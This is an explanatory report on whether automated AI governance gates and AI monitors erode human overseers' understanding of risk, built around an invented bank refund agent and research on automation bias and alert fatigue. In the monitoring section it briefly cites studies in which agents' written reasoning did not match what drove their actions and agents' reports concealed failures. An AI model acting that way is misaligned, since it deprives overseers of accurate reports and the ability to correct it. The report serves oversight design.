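# Do Automated AI Governance Checks Reduce Human Understanding of Risk?

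## How automated checks on AI work, and what overseers need to know

Automated AI governance checks are software controls that determine whether a company may release a model, whether an AI agent may take an action, or whether a legal requirement counts as met. (An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software.) Each check is an automated gate, which lets something through or stops it without a person deciding the individual case. Organisations link these gates with monitoring software and compliance records into a governance pipeline, which an AI system passes through before and after it goes into use.

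People remain responsible for what an AI system does. An overseer is a person whose job includes noticing the risks of a deployed system and acting on them, and the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Automated gates take over much of the checking that an overseer would otherwise do by hand, so the overseer may miss what they would have learned by doing it.

### A refund agent and its gates

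Suppose a bank deploys an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in about a duplicated card charge or a disputed fee, the agent reads the message, looks up the account, works out whether the bank owes money, pays any refund due and replies. The bank and its figures are invented, but the five gates around its agent follow methods that companies sell or researchers have proposed.

Before release, the bank runs the agent through 1,000 simulated conversations and requires it to handle at least 97% correctly. It handles 981, and the release software records a pass. Anthropic argues in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that teams without such tests find faults only once customers are affected, and that fixing one fault then tends to cause another. An engineer who reads the 19 failed conversations may learn a good deal about the agent.

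The overseer, however, may see only "98.1%, pass". If 20 of the test conversations involved relatives of a customer who had died, and 15 of the 19 failures were among those 20, the agent gets three in four such cases wrong, but the overall score doesn't show this. Tests can also miss rare faults entirely. A fault that affects one conversation in 5,000 has about an 82% chance of never appearing in 1,000 independent trials. If the bank receives 20,000 requests a day, the same fault will affect about four customers daily. More tests would help, up to a point. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on human oversight, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions and failures beforehand.

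The bank also has a written refund policy, and its engineers turn part of it into rules that software can evaluate, a practice called policy as code. This translation can introduce small errors, even in a vendor's own teaching material. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a language for writing permissions called Cedar. Its guide *Understanding Cedar policies* starts from a requirement that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits a refund when the amount is less than 500. The code therefore doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500, which the written requirement allows.

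Units can also cause errors. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an Amazon article, includes a rule that permits refunds of up to $2,500 during business hours. The software compares the amount "in whatever units the tool declares", so if a payment tool counts in cents, a limit of 2500 means $25. An overseer who sees that the refund policy is "active" learns that a rule exists and that the software applies it, but not whether the rule matches the policy. Some of the policy may also have no coded counterpart. For example, an instruction to be careful with vulnerable customers does not correspond to any field in a payment request.

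Once the agent is running, the coded rules apply to each action it attempts. AWS describes a gateway that intercepts every action passing through it and evaluates the action outside the agent's code, so the result does not depend on how a developer built the agent. The basic results are permission and refusal, and *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents in companies, adds escalation. In the bank's version, an overseer would see the escalated cases and a running count of the rest.

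A gate that looks at one action at a time misses patterns. A customer with a doubtful claim for $2,400 might obtain six refunds of $400, each within the limit. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take the agent's earlier steps into account. They treat a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes to take next, and the state of the organisation. In symbols,

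p = f(identity, path so far, next action, organisational state),

where p is the probability that the action would violate the policy. A rule of this form could catch the sixth payment, or the second. Someone at the bank still has to choose the value of p at which the gate intervenes, and the authors list the calibration of risk among the open problems. Even a well-calibrated rule of this type checks compliance with the policy. An $80 refund that the bank does not owe can satisfy every condition in the code.

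The fourth gate is a monitor, a separate AI model that reads transcripts of the agent's work, which contain the customer's messages and the agent's written reasoning, tool use and replies. The monitor scores each transcript and raises an alert if the score is high enough. The bank has set it to suspend the payment until someone responds. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes one way to build such a monitor. The method reads a company's design documents and code, arranges the rules it finds into a tree with links back to the source, and turns the tree into instructions for AI classifiers that check activity as it happens. It includes human review and produces written reasons that an auditor can inspect.

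Most transcripts raise no alert, and the overseer never reads them. A day without alerts can mean that the agent behaved well, or that it failed in a way the monitor's instructions do not cover. The transcript may also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. A monitor that reads only the agent's account of a refund has the same weakness as a person who does so, and comparing the account with the bank's payment records would help both.

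The last type of automated check is software that collects compliance evidence. It sends questionnaires to the team that runs the agent, gathers test reports and log settings, and marks each legal requirement as met or unmet. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how much such a mark can leave out. Questionnaire answers may be similar for a system with no formal performance measures and one with good measures but nobody monitoring it in use. A third system may be monitored but have no agreed threshold for action. Each fault needs a different repair. The paper's software sorts the answers into specific types of deficiency, but it still relies on what the team wrote, so a confident wrong answer could pass through.

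### Why organisations automate the checks

The refund agent handles 20,000 requests a day, or 160,000 actions if each request takes eight. A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each action would need about 1,330 hours, or 167 eight-hour shifts, to review one day of the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents in general produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. Asking a person to approve each action does not solve this, because people stop paying close attention when they face a stream of approval requests.

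Software can keep up with the refund agent's 160,000 daily actions. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper on governing autonomous agents, describes an earlier system, AgentSpec, in which a developer writes rules that each specify a trigger, a condition and a response. In its tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. At five milliseconds a check, a day of the refund agent's actions would need about 13 minutes of computing time. The 90% figure comes from tests on code execution, so a bank could not assume the same rate for refunds. The bank would also want to know which unsafe actions AgentSpec missed.

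Fixed rules are also more consistent than a language model, which may respond differently to similar requests and which a customer can try to manipulate through the wording of a message. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for placing fixed rules outside the agent because nobody can predict or guarantee the model's decisions in advance, and says security engineers should therefore treat the model as untrusted. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same request. It also repeats its mistakes, so a rule that wrongly refuses a claim for exactly $500 would refuse every customer with that claim.

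Kaptein and colleagues define governing agents as balancing the share of tasks that agents complete against the legal, reputational and other costs of running them. Those costs should include staff time and testing. According to Mitchell and colleagues, thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost so much more than tests of single answers that most organisations cannot afford reliable coverage. A bank that cannot test everything before release has a strong reason to check actions as they occur, and at this volume only software can check every action.

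### What an overseer needs to know

Researchers in aviation, medicine and the military call the knowledge overseers need situational awareness (or situation awareness). Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, gave the standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies it to people who work with AI. It has three levels: perception of the relevant elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehension of what they mean, and projection of "their status in the near future". AI researchers also use "situational awareness" in a different sense, for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

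For the refund agent, perception might mean noticing that refunds to accounts less than a month old have risen from 3% to 9% of the total in a week. Comprehension would mean knowing that the rise happened because customers found wording that the agent accepts as proof of a duplicated charge. Projection would include expecting losses to grow quickly if the bank raises the refund limit on Monday as planned. All this could happen without any of the five gates failing. Every payment was under $500 and complied with the coded policy, and the test conversations did not include the phrase.

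The overseer in this story decides whether to suspend the agent, tighten a rule, delay a release or call in an engineer. These decisions concern the whole system, and the overseer does not approve individual refunds. The National Academies call such a position "on the loop". People in it cannot be expected to step in before an error occurs, but they may be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves.

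To make those decisions well, the overseer needs to know what the agent does, including which tools it can use, what data it relies on and what it is working on now. The National Academies say people should be aware of an AI system's goals, the state of its tasks, the validity of its data, its confidence and its likely next actions. The overseer also needs to know how the agent fails. Knowing that its error rate is 1.9% helps, but it is more useful to know that the agent handles bereavement cases badly and can be persuaded to accept weak evidence.

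Overseers also need to know what each automated check covers. An overseer who believes that the payment rule checks both the amount and the merits of a claim has no reason to look for bad refunds elsewhere. If they know that the rule ignores the merits, they will look for them, perhaps in a weekly sample of paid claims.

All of this knowledge goes out of date, because the supplier may replace the model, an engineer may edit the agent's instructions, and customers learn what works. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that AI makes it unusually hard to keep an accurate mental picture of a system, because people cannot readily inspect how the system reaches its results and it can change without its users noticing. She is describing systems that keep learning while in use. The bank's agent may not do that, but a supplier's update can have much the same effect on an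 overseer whose mental picture predates it.

Overseers need more than awareness of a problem. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets out four necessary conditions for effective oversight. Operators need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer at the bank might understand the new-account problem and still lack permission to suspend the agent.

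### Measuring awareness

Asking overseers how well informed they feel is a poor way to find out whether they understand a system. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and objective measures of it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, takes a similar view. It reports an argument that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness, and notes that people who have just done well at a task tend to rate their awareness higher, whether or not it was.

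The best-supported alternative is to pause a simulation and ask questions. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a task at moments the participant cannot predict and ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* froze a flight simulation six times and asked 38 questions in all. Participants turned away from the displays to answer, so they could not look anything up. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness*, a trauma-care study in Iran, paused its scenario at minutes 3, 7 and 11. Its questionnaire had seven items on perception, four on comprehension and six on projection.

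A bank could adapt the method by replaying a recorded day of the refund agent's work on the overseer's usual screens. It would blank the screens without warning and ask the overseer which type of refund had risen most in the past two hours, why the gate had refused the last group of payments, and what would happen to the queue if the supplier's new model went live at noon. The answers would show which level of awareness is weak and suggest what to fix. For example, a larger chart would not help an overseer who notices the rise but cannot explain it.

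Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. The figure was 64% for a rival technique that asks questions while the task continues and the displays remain visible. These percentages are encouraging, but they measure agreement with the researchers' expectations, and Endsley, who developed SAGAT, carried out the meta-analysis behind them. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is limited and mixed. Someone also has to analyse the job in detail before writing the questions, and researchers disagree about whether pausing the task to ask them disturbs performance.

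The concept of situation awareness also has critics. One, quoted by Moens and colleagues, calls it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", and others object that three separate levels oversimplify how people make sense of events. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. An overseer can understand the agent and still act too late, or understand little and avoid incidents by luck, so few incidents at the bank would be weak evidence that anyone there understands the agent.

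Most of this research concerns clinicians, pilots and drivers, whose situations change within minutes. Some of an AI overseer's work is similar, such as responding to a sudden run of suspicious payments. Knowing that the payment rule ignores the merits of a claim is more like lasting knowledge of how a machine works, and testing it does not require freezing a screen. The three levels still help sort what the overseer knows, but the published accuracy figures should not be applied to AI governance without new trials.

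### People, organisations and dashboards

An organisation can have all the relevant facts without anyone in it understanding the situation. At the bank, an engineer knows that the supplier replaced the model on Tuesday. A fraud analyst has seen refunds to new accounts rise since Wednesday, and someone in the complaints team has noticed that several customers use the same odd phrase. Each fact is in a different system, and the overseer who could suspend the agent has heard none of them.

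Under Endsley's definition, which the National Academies adopt, a team has good awareness to the extent that each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. If the member who needs a piece of information lacks it, it is not enough that others have it. Shared awareness, a narrower idea, is the degree to which members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. The bank's engineer and its complaints team do not need most of each other's knowledge, but both need to know that the model changed on Tuesday.

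Some researchers, as Moens and colleagues describe, locate awareness in the whole arrangement of people, tools and interfaces. This view partly fits a governance pipeline, because no one person could keep track of everything that passes through it. But it also makes it easy to conclude that the bank is aware of something just because it is in the logs. Nobody will suspend the agent because of a log entry they haven't read, so what particular people know remains the more useful test for questions of responsibility.

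The same applies to dashboards. The bank's dashboard might show accurate, current figures for the test score, refused payments and open alerts, along with a row of green compliance marks. The overseer can perceive all of this but can comprehend it only by knowing what each number measures and leaves out. The EDPS warns that operators without accurate, interpretable and timely information may lack the awareness to detect errors as they happen. It cites Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were allowed to override the result, but the way the system presented it made it hard to judge whether a classification suited the person. Heavy workloads, poor training and managers who discouraged overrides made the problem worse.

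Better displays can help. The National Academies recommend fitting displays to each role and letting people switch to a colleague's view of the same information. For instance, the bank might put the model change and the rise in refunds on one timeline so that the overseer could connect them.

The bank cannot realistically replace the gates by checking all 160,000 daily actions by hand. It can still choose which cases people examine, what each gate shows them and how often it tests their understanding. Do automated gates leave the people responsible for an AI system knowing less about its risks than they otherwise would, and how can an organisation design the gates to prevent that?

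## Automation complacency and automation bias

Automated gates could leave an overseer less informed by giving them less reason to look. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias means following an automated system's output despite other evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not report it.

Suppose the bank's overseer reviews 50 paid refunds every Friday. After six months of samples with almost no mistakes, they still open all 50 but read only ten carefully. If the bank needed someone to read all 50, this is complacency, even in weeks when the other 40 contain no mistakes, because the term describes how a person checks.

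Automation bias concerns the decision a person reaches. For example, the monitor might suspend a refund as probable fraud even though the account history on the same screen shows that the bank charged the customer twice. If the overseer rejects the refund anyway, psychologists call the mistake an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when the monitor raises no alert about the rise in refunds to new accounts and the overseer concludes that nothing is wrong despite having a chart of the rise in view.

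Complacency often leads to errors of omission, because someone who no longer reads the charts will miss any problem the monitor fails to detect. But a person can also study all the evidence and still give the software's answer too much weight.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and traced both to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. The person shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. If nothing goes wrong, this saves effort with no visible harm, so the habit grows. On this account, automation bias works similarly, because a person who already has a recommendation collects less of the other evidence or looks at it without taking it in. Experts are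 susceptible to both, and simple practice does not eliminate complacency.

Noticing a failure should make people pay attention again. At the bank, this correction would be weak, because if the overseer skims 40 refunds and one of them paid $80 to a customer who was owed nothing, the overseer will probably never be told.

### Watching for rare failures

In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then ask people to watch the automation. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm stops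 working. Managers have traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the operator has no sound basis for judging its decisions. She called this monitoring role "an impossible task".

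This applies only partly to the refund agent. Nobody could follow 160,000 actions a day, but a person with the account records can usually tell whether the bank owes a particular customer money. The bank's difficulty is mainly volume, so a person can still check a sample well.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. If the bank's payment service starts to fail and the agent retries each payment until it goes through, the dashboard will show every refund completed while the service gets worse.

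### What the experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed. For some participants, the software's detection rate stayed constant at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose software had a variable rate.

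Predictability seems to have mattered as well as quality, because the constant condition included software that was consistently poor. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the software. They caught failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. This supports the attention account and suggests that Bainbridge's half-hour limit is too strict for some tasks. However, researchers need frequent failures to measure detection rates, while an overseer may wait months for a serious one. An overseer who also answers escalations, writes reports and attends meetings is more like the participants who had to fly the aircraft.

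The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what people do when an automated aid is wrong. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight. Participants kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and said that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

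People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59%.) They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

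Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. It gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. These totals count every event equally, but a bank would care much more about a fraud that its monitor missed than about an ordinary refund.

In another experiment in the same report, 144 students flew the simulation alone or in pairs, after different kinds of training. Some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid. Neither a second crew member nor the prompt reduced errors of either type, and telling people that they must verify instructions did not help significantly. Explaining the two types of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission. The EU's AI Act expects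 overseers to remain aware of automation bias. On this evidence, such awareness might help them question a wrong alert but not notice a missing one.

Professional pilots make these mistakes too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes misled them. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. If a bank investigated a missed fraud by asking the overseer what they had looked at, the overseer could therefore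 give a wrong answer while believing it was true.

Similar errors occur in medicine. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with a decision-support system that sometimes gave wrong recommendations. The wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

### How much the software decides

A person who misses a failure may also understand the situation less well once they learn of it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task using an expert system, a program that applies coded specialist knowledge, and then made the system fail. Low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. The researchers thought it was most likely caused by a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

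Later results were less uniform. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a range of ways to divide a fast-changing control task between a person and a computer. Participants tended to have higher situation awareness with more automation, although they also reported a higher workload.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with the results using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when two rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they match. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The average correlation with situational awareness was −0.29. Of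 the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five pointed to a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

The analysts then looked at six experiments comparing software that collects and analyses information with software that chooses or carries out an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance.

If the pattern holds for AI governance, it matters whether the bank's software informs a person or decides in their place. A monitor that groups suspicious refunds and shows them to the overseer informs, while a payment rule that permits or refuses a refund decides. The comparison with the experiments is loose, because participants had to take over the task by hand, whereas the bank's overseer would more often have to decide quickly whether to suspend the agent.

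Jamieson and Skraaning, in a published exchange with Kaber, doubt that experiments on levels of automation can be used to predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems behave in ways you can't see by studying their parts. A flight simulation or navigation task has no supplier who replaces the model and no customers who learn which phrases work on it. The experiments make a loss of awareness at the bank plausible, but we can't use them to estimate how large it would be.

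### Why a better AI can get a worse check

People who search images for a target miss it more often when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target tend to end each search sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report one.

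As an AI system becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer and so harder for a reviewer to find, regardless of how much the reviewer trusts the system. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, told American Banker in *Another potential AI problem* that "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error".

Results can improve even when a reviewer catches a smaller share of errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 refunds and misses errors at the rates Wolfe and his colleagues found. If the agent gets 10% of the refunds wrong, it makes 100 errors and the reviewer misses 16. If a better agent gets 1% wrong, it makes ten errors and the reviewer misses three. The share missed nearly doubles, but far fewer customers are affected.

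Being used to rare errors becomes a problem if the error rate goes back up without anyone knowing. If a supplier's update returned the agent to 100 errors per 1,000 refunds, a reviewer who was used to rare errors and still missed 30% of them would let through 30 bad refunds, compared with 16 for a reviewer used to the old agent. People adjust as they find more targets, so the gap should shrink, but it is largest just after the change, when the bank most needs to notice that the error rate has risen. Reading a refund transcript differs from scanning an image, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the bank's results.

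### Evidence from people who review AI output

AI agents are recent, and much of the evidence about their reviewers consists of observation and opinion. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced software developers who supervise coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automated checks of individual functions. Unit tests are a simple automated gate, and an overseer at the bank might rely on "98.1%, pass" in a similar way. The finding does not establish how many faults the developers miss by relying on the tests, or whether they would have missed fewer without them.

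American Banker reports a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, that asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first, with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives, with 27%. Respondents chose from a list of causes, and their answers reflect bankers' concerns rather than how often reviewers make mistakes.

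An experimental design published in May 2026 addresses the question more directly. In the proposed experiment, 200 people would check an AI system's judgements about phishing emails, to test whether long runs of correct judgements make people worse at catching the next error. The design includes hypotheses, but there are no results yet to compare with the older experiments.

### When checking less makes sense

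The definition of complacency includes the words "too little", so it depends on a view of how much checking is enough. Someone who checks a reliable system as often as an unreliable one is wasting time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In Hall's example, an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them.

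A simple calculation shows how reliability should affect checking. Let p be the probability that a refund is wrong, d the probability that a reviewer would spot the error, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the review. Looking only at the refund in question, a review is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a two-minute review costs $1, reviewers spot 80% of errors, and the loss from an error equals the amount refunded. If 2% of refunds are wrong, it pays to review any refund above $62.50. If the agent improves and only 0.5% are wrong, the threshold rises to $250, so an overseer who then stops reviewing $100 refunds is responding sensibly to the evidence. The bank might set the loss higher than the refund, for instance where a mistake would seriously harm a vulnerable customer.

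Reviews also show whether p has changed, which the formula doesn't account for. Take the overseer who reads ten of their 50 refunds each Friday. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, those ten have about a 40% chance of including at least one error, compared with 92% for all 50. Reading ten might be reasonable if the overseer has another quick way to learn about updates and their effects. If they don't, reading fewer refunds saves time but leaves them knowing less about the system.

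To tell whether someone has good reason to check less or is complacent, the bank could look at whether they check more when the stakes are higher or when they get new information. Someone with good reason will still read the large refunds, and will read more of everything for a while after the supplier changes the model. They should also be able to say what error rate they are assuming and where they got it. A complacent person would check little in all these conditions. Access logs would provide better evidence than interviews, given how unreliable the pilots' memories were.

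Skitka's participants followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Too much trust in machines doesn't easily explain this, because someone who expects nearly one instruction in five to be wrong has good reason to check an accurate gauge.

Busy people may knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save effort for other tasks, a defence of such behaviour that *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) attributes to the researchers Wickens and Dixon. This may explain part of Skitka's result, but the students with the aid did not steer significantly better than those without it, so the effort they saved did not visibly improve their main manual task. Participants who felt that the aid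 let them hand over responsibility also made more errors of both kinds, which looks more like complacency than a deliberate choice to save effort. However, the participants were students earning course credit and had little to lose by being wrong.

People may miss errors for reasons other than complacency or automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a specialist to examine. It reduced mistakes by some specialists on some cases and increased them on others, and the harmful effects could occur even among people who said they distrusted the software. False prompts, for example, use up time and concentration that a specialist needs for the rest of the image. Specialists who know that the software will also mark suspicious areas may require stronger signs of cancer before they act on a borderline feature without a prompt.

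These causes call for different remedies. If the bank's records show that a reviewer never opened the account history behind a bad refund, the reviewer may have been complacent, or may have had too many cases to read. If the reviewer opened the history, spent two minutes on it and approved the refund because the monitor had not flagged it, they need to know what the monitor can't detect and how much evidence the bank expects before it pays. Telling them to look more carefully is unlikely to help.

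## Alert fatigue in security operations and AI monitoring

Overseers may also stop checking because a monitor raises too many alerts. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts because they are numerous, repetitive or often false. Approval fatigue is the same decline in attention among people who must repeatedly approve actions.

Much of the field evidence comes from computer security, where companies employ people to sort automated alerts. AI companies now monitor their own agents in a similar way. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes human reviewers who judge each transcript that an AI monitor flags and decide how to respond.

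### How an analyst handles an alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its tools compare activity with "signatures", which are patterns typical of known attacks, and send alerts to a central system. That system combines related alerts with other records and presents the result to an analyst, who decides whether the threat is real.

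For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security operations centre (SOC) staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. One interviewee's customer sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to insert it through web forms. Each sale therefore triggered a false alert at the SOC about an attack on the database.

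An analyst who gets such an alert has to find out which server it concerns, whether the activity is still going on and what the message contained. If the message was a furniture order, the analyst closes the alert, and the next sale triggers another. The SOC can't switch off the signature because it also detects real attacks.

Analysts rely heavily on knowing what is normal for their organisation. Analysts at one security operations centre (SOC) spent time investigating a surge in an unusual type of network traffic. The traffic came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either.

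### What "99% false positives" means

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often reported attacks that hadn't happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. One lead analyst said in an interview, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them all.

When the researchers asked what people meant by this, they found that most of these alerts were "benign triggers", where the tool had correctly detected what it was designed to detect but there was a legitimate explanation. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened. For example, a tool may correctly report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java, but a company that needs the old version will ignore the alert.

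The two problems need different solutions. Suppose the bank's monitor flags 300 identical refunds in ten minutes, and the agent paid them because the bank had decided to compensate everyone affected by an outage. The monitor correctly detected the pattern, so a more accurate monitor would flag the refunds too. Giving the monitor or the reviewer information about the outage would help more.

Alahmadi and her colleagues recruited participants through senior managers, mostly at security companies, and the 99% is one person's estimate. Yang, Iyer and Wang instead collected records of 115 million network alerts that one SOC received between 2018 and 2022, a period with 11 known successful attacks. That is about 79,000 alerts a day and more than ten million for each successful attack. An alert on that network would therefore rarely have led an analyst to a successful attack. The share of false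 alarms can't be calculated from this ratio, because many of the other alerts may have concerned real attempts that failed.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, lists three ways analysts cope with alert fatigue: using rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the tool's own severity score. An attacker whose activity falls into a suppressed or low-severity class may then go unnoticed.

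### The Target breach

In November 2013, attackers entered the network of the US retailer Target and installed software that copied card details from its tills. According to a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the attackers began installing a second program on 30 November to move the stolen data out. Target's detection system, made by the security company FireEye, raised an urgent alert at each installation. Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server.

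Target's security staff in Bangalore saw an alert and passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The attackers began transferring data out on 2 December, about two days after they first installed the malware. Target's managers testified that the Department of Justice told them of the breach on 12 December. The attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards.

FireEye's system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target had turned that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, quotes a Reuters report in which two experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned it off. The experts said customers did this because the function sometimes mistook legitimate data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. If Target had the same reason, false alarms had weakened its defences before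 anyone ignored an alert. The post also mentions the breach at the retailer Neiman Marcus, where staff dismissed almost 60,000 alarms as false positives.

Researchers often cite Target as a case of alert fatigue. For example, *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, uses it to illustrate the risk of "drowning in noise". However, the Senate staff worked from press reports and expert analyses, which are stronger evidence that Target did not act than of why it did not. The Minneapolis team may have stopped trusting the system. But staff in Bangalore took the alert seriously enough to escalate it, so the problem may also have been how the two offices worked together.

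### AI-assisted triage

Many SOCs hope that AI will shorten the alert queue. *CORTEX* describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' past decisions, closes alerts that look benign and escalates critical ones. Such systems reportedly save a lot of work while missing few threats.

Analysts who choose how to use a language model seem to want help understanding events and writing about them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study in which 45 analysts at a working SOC sent a model 3,090 queries over ten months, or about seven each per month. They mostly asked it to interpret technical records, help them make sense of events and improve their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. The paper also summarises a study in which 18 analysts worked with 50 real incidents. Summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, while those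 written jointly with analysts were easier to read and could save effort.

A model that explains a record helps the analyst understand the alert but still leaves them to handle it. Having the model close the alert saves more time, but the analyst never sees the case. In Alahmadi's survey, 17 of 20 respondents agreed that knowing the network's state helped them judge alerts, and nobody disagreed. Sorting benign alerts is tedious, but it is probably one of the ways analysts learn what is normal.

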